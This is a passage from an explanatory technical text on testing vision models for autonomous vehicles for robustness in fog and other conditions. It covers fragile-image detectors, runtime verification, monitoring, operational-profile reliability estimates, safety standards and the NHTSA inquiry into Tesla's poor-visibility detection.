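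This test can miss a change in the lower tail, where the fragile images are. Suppose 8% of validation frames and 11% of production frames have a stability below 0.75, and the curves are no farther apart anywhere else. The 3-point gap is below the limit. But if the engineer chose the 0.75 threshold in advance, she can test the difference in that share directly. Its standard error is √(0.083 × 0.917 × (1/10,000 + 1/1,000)) = 0.009, so the gap is more than 3 standard errors and unlikely to be chance.

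Both calculations assume that frames are independent, but frames from the same drive are correlated. A permutation test avoids this assumption. The engineer pools the drives, randomly relabels whole drives as "validation" or "production", and recomputes the gap. If only 10 of 1,000 shuffles produce a gap at least as large as the real one, the p-value is about 0.01. She should also allow for repeated testing, because a weekly test at the 5% level will raise two or three false alarms a year.

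The share of frames with low stability can rise in production even if the model handles every condition as well as before, because difficult conditions may have become more common. Suppose that 3% of validation frames showed fog, and that 32% of the foggy frames and 7.3% of the others had low stability. If 15% of production frames show fog and both rates stay the same, the overall share with low stability rises from 8% to 11%. The increase in fog explains the whole rise. If the rate within fog had also risen, the engineer would look for something new, such as denser fog or a dirty lens.

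A profile can improve while the model gets worse, if thicker fog makes the model's predictions on fragile frames stable but wrong. The engineer therefore has to label at least part of the random sample as well as measure its stability.

Some shifts come from the software that surrounds the model. HawkEye, a debugging tool that Meta described in December 2023, shows how a large company traces them. It covers recommendation and ranking models, which can take thousands of named inputs each. An alert may start with odd predictions or a shift in the distribution of an input. HawkEye then helps the engineer on call work backwards through a decision tree:

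- It checks which model's predictions got worse at the same time as the product, and whether a new version of that model had just gone live.
- It samples the model's inputs and predictions to find which inputs changed together with the predictions.
- It follows a suspect input back through the data pipelines that produced it, or follows a suspect model version back to its training data.

According to Meta, HawkEye cut the time spent on debugging production problems by an order of magnitude. A team with road images could debug in the same sequence. If stability fell on the day of a camera update, new image compression is a more likely cause than fog. But HawkEye does not measure the robustness of single inputs. Pixels are also not named features, so the team would first have to compute quantities such as brightness, contrast and estimated visibility for each frame.

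### Two detectors of fragile images

Zhong and colleagues built two detectors that test whether an unlabelled image is fragile. They meant the detectors to warn users in real time, but an engineer can also use them to choose frames from telemetry.

DeepRobust-W, the detector also tested on driving frames, is a small network whose input is the output of the model's second-to-last layer. Checking a new image means running the model and this network once each. The method requires access to the model's internals and training data.

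DeepRobust-B needs only the model's answers. It makes 15 randomly altered copies of the image and measures how varied the answers are with the Simpson index:

λ = p₁² + p₂² + … + p_k²

where p₁ is the share of copies that the model assigns to class 1, and so on for all k classes. The index is the chance that two copies picked at random, with replacement, get the same answer. If 9 of 15 copies get "pedestrian", 4 get "cyclist" and 2 get "empty road", λ = 0.36 + 0.07 + 0.02 = 0.45. If all 15 get the same answer, λ = 1. The detector flags an image when λ is at or below a cutoff.

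Zhong and colleagues set the cutoff at the highest λ of any fragile image in a labelled set. Taken literally, this rule fails if the set contains even one robustly wrong image, because that image has a neighbour accuracy of 0 and a λ of 1. The cutoff then becomes 1, and the detector flags every image. A cutoff that catches, say, 95% of the labelled fragile images would be safer.

The Simpson index can also be high when prediction stability is low. If the model answers "empty road" for the original and "pedestrian" for all 15 copies, λ is 1 because the answers for the copies all agree, but stability is 0 because none of them match the original. Since both measures use the same model runs, an engineer can record both.

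The table gives the average F1 score over nine combinations of network and dataset. The confidence baseline flags an image when the model's confidence in its answer is below a cutoff. The random baseline flags as many images as DeepRobust-W does. The averages for the two baselines were calculated from the nine separate scores.

| Method | Fragile below 0.75 | Fragile below 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepRobust-B | 96.5% | 72.9% |
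| DeepRobust-W | 76.9% | 61.1% |
| Random | 46.8% | 18.1% |
| Confidence | 25.7% | 15.0% |

Flagging images by low confidence did worse than random flagging because it flagged so few images. For one CIFAR-10 network, about 86% of the images it flagged were fragile, but it found only about a quarter of all the fragile ones. It missed the images that the model classified confidently but got wrong after a small rotation. Zhong and colleagues used only one confidence cutoff, though, and a stricter one would have caught more fragile images but also raised more false alarms.

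DeepRobust-B's score of 96.5% mainly shows that a small sample of altered versions of an image predicts the result for other versions of the same kind. Zhong and colleagues defined fragile images by rotations of up to 30 degrees and small shifts, and the detector makes its 15 copies with the same rotations and shifts. The score doesn't measure whether the detector would find images that are fragile in fog. To find those with DeepRobust-B, an engineer would have to make hazy copies. To find them with DeepRobust-W, the engineer would have to retrain it on labels from hazy copies.

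DeepRobust-W's task is harder because it doesn't use altered versions of the new image. Changing its training data can reduce the number of fragile images it misses, at the expense of more false alarms. When Zhong and colleagues included more fragile images in its training, recall at the 0.50 threshold rose from 52% to 70% on one CIFAR-10 network, while precision fell from 66% to 54%. A team that has time to inspect more frames might accept this tradeoff, particularly since the detector missed many of the fragile driving frames.

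DeepRobust-B is fast on small images. Altering a CIFAR-10 image and running the network on it took an average of 0.031 milliseconds in batches of 100, so 15 altered copies took less than half a millisecond. But a high-definition camera frame has about 2,000 times as many pixels, and driving models are much larger than the CIFAR-10 networks, so Zhong and colleagues consider the method unrealistic inside a car. The method also fails for steering models, which output angles, because two altered copies almost never get exactly the same angle. An engineer who checks steering frames after the drive could measure the spread of the angles instead.

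### Can the model's own scores reveal a short radius?

The logit margin is a model's highest class score minus its second highest, which is the gap used in multi-level splitting with its sign reversed. It is 4.0 on the clear photograph of the pedestrian and 0.2 at fog step 4. The model already computes these scores, so a detector based on the margin adds almost no computation. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues studied when such a detector works (*Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, 2024).

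Their central idea is margin consistency. If r(x) is the robustness radius of image x and g(x) is its logit margin, a model is margin-consistent when, for any two images,

r(x₁) ≤ r(x₂) exactly when g(x₁) ≤ g(x₂)

so both measures put the images in the same order. Ngnawé and colleagues prove that this is the exact condition for the logit margin to be a perfect detector. If a model is margin-consistent, then for every distance there is a cutoff on the logit margin that separates the images with a shorter radius from the rest. If such a cutoff exists for every distance, the model is margin-consistent.

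For example, suppose three images have radii of 3, 7 and 12 brightness levels and logit margins of 0.5, 1.8 and 4.0. The engineer can find the images with a radius of 8 or less by flagging every margin up to 1.8. If the last two margins were swapped, the image with radius 7 would have a margin of 4.0 and the image with radius 12 would have a margin of 1.8. No cutoff would then flag the image with radius 7 without also flagging the one with radius 12.

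Real models are only approximately margin-consistent. Ngnawé and colleagues tested 32 networks trained to resist attacks, 19 on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100. They used an attack to estimate the radius of each of the 10,000 test images, then used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how well the radius agreed with the logit margin. This correlation is the share of image pairs that the two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The correlation was between 0.68 and 0.85 for 30 of the networks. A correlation of 0.80 means that the two measures agree on the order of 90% of pairs.

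They then used the logit margin to find fragile images, those with a radius of 8 levels or less. For the same 30 networks, a randomly chosen fragile image had a smaller logit margin than a randomly chosen robust one 93% to 98% of the time. With the cutoff set to catch 95% of the fragile images, the detector also flagged 12% to 33% of the robust ones. On ImageNet, with 1,000 images, five networks and a distance of 4 levels, it flagged 25% to 36% of the robust images.

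Despite these results, the detector isn't selective enough for telemetry. One of the best CIFAR-10 networks was both correct and robust on only 51% of the images, so the detector could flag about half of all inputs. An engineer would do better to sort the frames by logit margin and inspect those with the smallest margins first.

Two CIFAR-10 networks did much worse, with rank correlations of 0.28 and 0.43. To catch 95% of their fragile images, the detector had to flag about 83% of the robust ones. Both networks were trained to enlarge the radius directly, but Ngnawé and colleagues don't establish that this caused the problem. A network's overall robustness doesn't reveal the problem either, since one of the two was among the most robust of the 19. The engineer therefore has to attack some of her own validation images to measure the correlation. A few hundred may be enough, because the estimated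 correlation varied little with the number of images.

When the correlation is too low, a small extra network can help. Ngnawé and colleagues trained one on the features of 5,000 training images to predict each image's radius. For the two networks being checked, it raised the correlations to 0.57 and 0.62, and cut false alarms from about 83% of robust images to 51% for one and 33% for the other.

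The method is limited to robustly trained models because an attack can change an ordinary network's answer on virtually any image by altering it slightly. At 8 levels, every image is fragile for such a network, so the method cannot separate fragile images from robust ones. This also helps explain why confidence, which is closely related to the logit margin, did so badly in the test by Zhong and colleagues. They used ordinary networks and looked for fragility under rotation, which the distance to the nearest pixel-level failure may not reflect.

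Adversarial training can reduce accuracy in fog, so a robustly trained model may be a poor choice for a team worried about fog. The logit margin would also rank frames by their resistance to small pixel changes, which is an unreliable guide to how much fog a model can withstand. Ngnawé and colleagues measured margin consistency only on images like those the networks trained on, and left other kinds of input to future research. Images of real fog could be among those other kinds if the training data contained little of it.

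### Verifying each input as it arrives

*Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) estimates each input's robustness radius and rejects the input if the radius is too short. It uses an incomplete verifier, which may fail to prove that a safe distance is safe. A binary search with this verifier gives an approximate radius that is never longer than the true one, apart from the search's small tolerance.

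On a digit classifier with only 100 neurons, a complete verifier averaged 11 seconds per check, while the incomplete one took less than a second. The approximate radius was between 44% and 100% of the exact one, except on images where it was 0. For larger networks, Liu and colleagues could not compute exact radii even after several days, so they don't know how close the approximation was. For input checking, the closeness of the approximation matters less than whether the approximate radius still separates right answers from wrong ones.

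For the digit classifier with 100 neurons, the average approximate radius was about 5.8 brightness levels for correctly classified images and 1.4 for misclassified ones. Images attacked with FGSM, which changes the image in a single large step, had average radii of about 2 levels. Attacks that search for the smallest possible change produced images with average radii of half a level or less, because these attacks stop just after crossing the model boundary.

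For a larger digit classifier, with an accuracy of 98.6%, Liu and colleagues set the minimum radius at 0.01, or about 2.6 levels. The table shows what share of the first 100 images of each kind this limit rejected:

| Kind of image | Rejected |
|---|---|
| Correctly classified | 3% |
| Misclassified, not attacked | 75% |
| FGSM attack, 0.1 step | 95% |
| FGSM attack, 0.05 step | 100% |
| Two attacks that seek the smallest change | 100% |

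Most of the rejected images would be ones the classifier got right, because errors are rare. Of 10,000 ordinary test images, it misclassifies 138. At the rates in the table, the check rejects about 104 of these and about 296 correct ones, so only about a quarter of the rejected images are errors. Accuracy is 98.6% on all the images and about 99.6% on the accepted ones. The check is useful if a person or a backup system can handle the 4% of images it rejects.

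The check worked less well on CIFAR-10, where the network was only 74% accurate. Correctly classified images had an average radius of 0.43 levels, compared with 0.23 for misclassified ones, and images from FGSM attacks were nearly indistinguishable from correctly classified ones. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the network's low accuracy. The FGSM result also suggests that an attacker could evade the check by pushing an image well past the boundary instead of just beyond it.

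Liu and colleagues recognise that an attacker who knows about the check could look for misclassified images with a long radius. They also suggest testing whether the radii of recent inputs follow the same normal distribution as those of valid inputs. But the radii passed a test for a normal distribution in only 25 of their 34 networks, and the defence did worse when valid and attacked images arrived mixed together than when they arrived in separate blocks.

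Once the team has chosen a minimum radius, each new image needs only one verification run. A run took about a quarter of a second for the larger digit classifier and 1.7 seconds for the CIFAR-10 network, but both networks are tiny by current standards. Verification is still difficult for deep networks, as Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen point out. For a road model, the engineer would therefore have to test altered copies of each image instead.

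### Comparing each input with past ones

A deployed model may receive two similar images and give them different answers. Clemont, a tool that Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025) present in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, raises an alarm when this happens. It makes no altered copies and needs neither labels nor access to the model's internals. It stores every input and answer, and for each new input it returns

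all past inputs x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x)

If this set isn't empty, the engineer gets the conflicting images with the alarm, so she already has some of the similar images for step 5 of the triage. If the images show the same thing, at least one of the answers is wrong, but the alarm doesn't indicate which.

Clemont can measure the similarity between images in two ways. For small pixel changes, it uses the largest change to any pixel, with a limit of 8 levels for CIFAR images and 4 for ImageNet. For changes in weather or style, it compares the 384 numbers that DINOv2, a separate vision network, produces for each image.

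Searching a growing history of inputs before the next one arrives is difficult. The simplest method compares the new input with every stored one. For longer histories, Clemont can build an index, a data structure that lets it rule out most stored inputs without comparing each one to the new input. Rebuilding the index after every input would take too long, so Clemont keeps recent inputs in a short list, searches that list directly, and periodically adds them to the index. When distance is measured as the largest change to any pixel, Clemont can also divide the pixels among several processors, because two images are close only if they are close in every part.

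Gupta and colleagues ran the monitor on up to 10.5 million inputs with 12 or 24 numbers each, and on ImageNet images with about 150,000 numbers each. The monitor's speed doesn't depend on the size of the model, and they tested it on networks with more than 350 million parameters. Each decision took a fraction of a second to a few seconds on the largest problems. The ImageNet test needed a computer with 256 gigabytes of memory, but the other tests ran on ordinary laptops with 8 gigabytes. On the benchmark datasets, the simple search was the fastest method because the histories were short.

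For the attack tests, they mixed attacked images into the stream and compared a weak network with a more robust one on each dataset. The violation rates were:

| Dataset | Weaker network | More robust network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 19.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.4% | 31.6% |
| ImageNet | 76.7% | 18.6% |

Gupta and colleagues print these figures under a percentage heading, as 0.948 and 0.196 for example, but they make sense only as fractions. Robust training reduces conflicts without eliminating them. The figures can't be used to estimate how often a monitor would raise an alarm in ordinary use, because the stream included images altered to fool the networks.

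In tests on damaged images, the violation rate usually fell as the damage got worse. Gupta and colleagues suspect that heavy damage changes an image so much that it no longer counts as similar to the original. As fog thickens, the monitor may likewise find fewer clear images that match the foggy ones, and the falling alarm rate would then look like an improvement.

Fog can also cause false alarms. In dense fog, two photographs of the same street, one with a pedestrian and one without, may differ by only 6 levels. With a limit of 8 levels, Clemont would treat them as similar and raise an alarm if the model correctly answered "pedestrian" for one and "empty road" for the other. The engineer could lower the limit, but the monitor would then find fewer real conflicts.

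Clemont cannot detect an error that the model makes consistently. Suppose fog lasts all day and the model answers "empty road" for every frame that contains a pedestrian. The monitor raises no alarm, because the foggy frames resemble each other and all get the same answer, while the clear frames from other days are too different to match. Prediction stability could be close to 1 on all these frames, so the detectors that use altered copies might also miss the error. A person could find it by labeling a random sample of the day's frames. If a pedestrian is visible in 5% of them, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one frame with a pedestrian.

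## What can the results support in a decision to deploy?

Once an engineer has confirmed a failure region on new data, the team has to decide whether the vehicle may operate in those conditions. The team can keep the vehicle out of them, add a sensor or a fallback, or retrain the model and test again. The benefit of each option depends on how often the vehicle encounters those conditions and how often the model fails in them.

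### Weighting each condition by how often it occurs

The expected failure rate is a sum over conditions:

expected failure rate = Σ (share of use in condition i) × (failure rate in condition i)

Suppose a failure means that the model misses a pedestrian until it is too late to stop, and a company has these estimates for its delivery vehicles:

| Condition | Share of encounters with pedestrians | Failure rate | Expected failures per 100,000 encounters |
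|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 70% | 0.05% | 35 |
| Clear night | 20% | 0.2% | 40 |
| Rain | 8% | 0.3% | 24 |
| Fog | 2% | 10% | 200 |
| All | 100% | 0.3% | 299 |

Fog makes up 2% of the encounters and causes 67% of the expected failures. The conditions must not overlap, so a foggy night has to count as either fog or night.

The same model can be much less safe on another route. On a valley route where fog accounts for 6% of encounters and the shares of the other conditions shrink in proportion, the total rises from 299 to about 695 failures.

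The estimate for fog is also the least certain, because foggy data are scarce. If the 10% comes from 30 failures in 300 independent encounters, its 95% interval runs from about 6.6% to 13.4%, or 132 to 268 fog failures per 100,000 encounters across all conditions. The share of fragile frames can't replace the failure rate in this sum, because the model may be right on a fragile frame.

### Choosing what to do about fog

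The company could exclude fog from the operational design domain, for example by requiring visibility of at least 200 m. That would leave 99 failures in 98,000 encounters, a rate of 0.1%. But the vehicle has to recognise the fog. If its fog detector misses a tenth of the foggy encounters, and these are as hard for the model as the ones it detects, 20 fog failures remain. If the detector also reports fog in 1% of the encounters without fog, it causes 980 needless interruptions, compared with 1,800 correct ones.

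A second sensor could let the vehicle keep driving. Suppose the camera misses 10% of pedestrians in fog, a radar misses 20%, and the vehicle brakes if either detects someone. If the misses are independent, the two sensors together miss 2% of pedestrians, and fog failures drop from 200 to 40. If the radar misses everyone the camera misses, for example because they are all far away, fog failures stay at 200. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) therefore advises developers not to assume independence and to measure the correlation where they can. It also recommends considering safety monitors, which are separate components that watch the vehicle and its surroundings so that safety depends less on the machine-learning model.

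The simplest fallback is to slow down. The model in the earlier fog calculations detects a pedestrian at up to about 46% of the visibility distance. If the vehicle takes half a second to react and then slows by 4 metres per second every second, it can stop within a distance d from a speed v when

0.5v + v² ÷ 8 ≤ d

This allows about 90 km/h at a visibility of 200 m, 62 km/h at 100 m and 42 km/h at 50 m. A pedestrian in grey clothes has less contrast to begin with, so a real limit would have to be lower.

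Retraining may reduce the failure rate in fog but raise it elsewhere. If it halves the rate in fog and doubles the rate on clear days, the total falls from 299 to 234. The engineer therefore has to measure every row of the table again.

### Joining robustness to an operational profile

The shares in the table are a rough operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input will occur in use. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, by Zhao, Huang and others, applies the same sum to thousands of small cells of the input space instead of four kinds of weather:

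λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Op_mλ_m

Here Opᵢ is the chance that the next input falls in cell i, λᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the model gets wrong, and λ is the chance that the model misclassifies the next input. The method has five steps:

1. Divide the input space into cells smaller than the separation between classes, so that all the inputs in a cell should have the same correct label.
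2. Estimate how likely each cell is from a sample of inputs. The researchers place a smooth bump at each input and add the bumps together, which requires no labels.
3. Take each cell's label from the labelled examples inside it. For an empty cell, use the model's most common answer on random inputs from the cell. Treat a cell with conflicting labels as a complete failure.
4. Run the model on random inputs from each cell and count the errors.
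5. Add up the weighted error rates. Use the uncertainty in both estimates to calculate an upper limit on λ.

The researchers first tried this on points in a square, which they divided into 62,500 cells. The average error rate over all cells was 0.30%, but the weighted rate was 0.49%, because inputs were most common near the boundary between the classes, where the model tended to fail.

Photographs have far too many possible cells for this, so the researchers used a neural network to compress each image to 8 numbers for MNIST digits and 16 for CIFAR-10. They divided this smaller space into cells and, for only the most likely ones, measured errors on slightly altered full-size images. The CIFAR-10 network had an error rate of 8.5% on ordinary test images and an estimated λ of 23.4%. The evaluation took 6.7 seconds per cell, or about 43 hours for 23,000 cells. The researchers gave no upper limit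 for MNIST or CIFAR-10.

They state six assumptions:

- The errors in the estimated cell probabilities and failure rates are independent.
- The classes are separated, and the available data show by how much.
- The data are a random sample of what the system will meet in use.
- Each cell contains inputs of only one class.
- The model does better than random guessing in every cell.
- Inputs are spread evenly within each cell.

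Several of these may not hold in fog. Fog brings the classes closer together, so a cell may contain images both with and without a pedestrian. Training data are also often balanced between classes and don't reflect real use, although the researchers point out that unlabelled operational data can supply the profile instead.

The assumption about random guessing is the most dangerous one in a failure region. Suppose a cell has no labelled examples, and the model answers "empty road" for 95% of its inputs although they all show a pedestrian. The method takes the majority answer, "empty road", as the correct label, so it records an error rate of 5% instead of 95%. The researchers recognise this problem and suggest finding such regions and having people label the inputs in them.

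Skipping the less likely cells can also hide the effect of fog. They suggest evaluating cells that cover 99% of the profile and assuming that the model always fails in the rest. This cautious assumption adds one percentage point to λ, more than three times the total failure rate in the weather table. Another of their suggestions is to give the remaining cells the average rate of the evaluated ones. If the remaining cells contain most of the fog, that average will be much too low.

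### Is robustness at known points evidence of safety?

Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that pointwise (per-input) robustness provides no evidence that an autonomous system as a whole is robust. They also object that it does not account for real-world examples. They think it may be impossible to verify some vision models against the properties that matter for a vehicle's safety.

Formal guarantees cover only small regions around individual points, as Grese and Pasareanu note, so even 10,000 such guarantees would cover almost none of the images a car's camera will capture.

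If the 10,000 images are a random sample of future driving and the model is robust on 9,500 of them, it will probably be robust on about 95% of future images too. Each proof still applies only to the image it was made for. The inference fails if future driving differs from the sample, for example because the engineers collected all their images in summer.

The objection also holds that changes too small to see are an unrealistic threat. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) make a related criticism from within robustness research in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*. They warn that testing without regard to the operational profile may waste effort on failures that are unrealistic or very rare in use, and propose searching for failures the system is relatively likely to meet.

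This criticism applies strongly to tests with tiny pixel changes and less to tests with fog, rotation or blur, which happen on roads. Probabilistic measures also help, but someone still has to choose a realistic distribution of changes. Even with both improvements, the engineer can't learn from these tests whether a missed pedestrian leads to a collision, or whether the vehicle chooses a bad path around a pedestrian it has detected.

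The objection is weakest when engineers use robustness to find faults. If people can see a pedestrian in light fog and the model can't, the model has a fault, however few images the engineer tested. Finding no failures is much weaker evidence. With no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ n. For 10,000 encounters, that limit is 3 failures per 10,000. If only 200 of those encounters were foggy, the limit for fog is 1.5%, or 150 failures per 10,000 foggy encounters.

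Robustness results can justify keeping a vehicle out of fog, but letting it drive in clear weather requires further evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend an assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to evidence. It should at least include a description of the system and its environment, the level of trustworthiness required, and reasons to believe that the system is trustworthy enough to deploy and will remain so as conditions change. A claim that the vehicle never drives in dense fog would need a failure curve to justify the visibility limit, tests of the fog detector, and road tests of what the vehicle does when the detector reports fog.

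### Safety standards and missing thresholds

A camera that works as designed can still fail to show a pedestrian in fog. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers such hazards, which arise without any malfunction. A condition that sets off hazardous behaviour is called a "triggering condition" in the standard. Developers have to identify these conditions, test how the system responds to them, and improve or restrict the function if the risk is too high. A failure region is a candidate triggering condition, and searching for fragile inputs is one way to find candidates that nobody listed in advance.

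ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, addresses unsafe behaviour caused by errors or inadequate outputs of a vehicle's AI components.

Choosing an acceptable failure rate in fog is harder. Pettersen and Zhu write that the industry has no standardised safety thresholds for detecting objects in bad weather, and that most of the tests governments have proposed lack numerical requirements for different conditions. Human drivers offer an implicit baseline, but people and detectors are hard to compare because they fail in different ways. A team therefore has to choose its own limit and justify it.

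### What a missed condition can cost

The investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance system shows what can happen when a system keeps operating in a condition it handles badly. NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024, initially covering four crashes and about 2.4 million vehicles. Tesla had begun replacing its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone in mid-2021. As part of that change, it introduced a degradation detector, software meant to detect when the cameras can't see well enough.

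In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect the poor visibility, or did not warn the driver, until just before the crash. In Tesla's responses, NHTSA found more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them the system had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla started work on an update to the degradation detector seven months later, the day after it reported the crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

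NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, asks for much of the information that a failure analysis by condition would produce. It requests the greatest distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, with the visibility or fog density where known. Tesla also has to list the conditions in which the system keeps driving, hands control to the driver, or can't recognise the condition. The letter also asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust were in the detector's training, validation and test data.

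The letter also covers the tradeoff between missed fog and false alarms. NHTSA asks what Tesla changed to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes affected how often the system missed real hazards. It also asks why Tesla changed a degradation warning from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. Finally, it asks about an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone.

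The investigation was still open in late 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the 24 requests. After a crash on 13 October, Digital Trends described the engineering analysis as still under way. NHTSA must complete that analysis before it can pursue a recall, according to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*. The agency was also examining six more crashes that may be related.

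These documents are not enough to show that a robustness analysis would have prevented the crashes. NHTSA is still asking Tesla which tests it ran, and a driver may not respond to a warning in time. The alleged defect also involves detecting poor visibility and warning the driver, which a test of the object detector alone would not cover.

An engineer can check this by running both detectors on the same fog series. If the object detector first misses the pedestrian at step 5 and the degradation detector first warns at step 7, the driver gets no warning at steps 5 and 6. The warning should come before step 5, and early enough for the driver to take over. At 90 km/h, a driver who needs three seconds to respond travels 75 m before starting to brake.

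### Do robustness findings predict failures in use?

Deciding to deploy means assuming that weaknesses found in testing resemble the failures that will occur on the road. The main studies behind these methods don't test that assumption. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, Zhong and colleagues, and Pettersen and Zhu don't compare their results with the later failures of a deployed system. Agnihotri and colleagues compared artificial damage with real bad weather, but they used a research dataset.

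To test the predictions directly, a team would record its predicted failure rate for each condition before release, then label a random sample of encounters from the deployed vehicles without changing the model. Conditions with high failure rates would be the easiest to check. At the rates in the weather table, a random sample of 10,000 encounters would include about 200 in fog, and about 20 of those should be failures. To find 20 failures on clear days, the team would have to label about 40,000 clear-day encounters.
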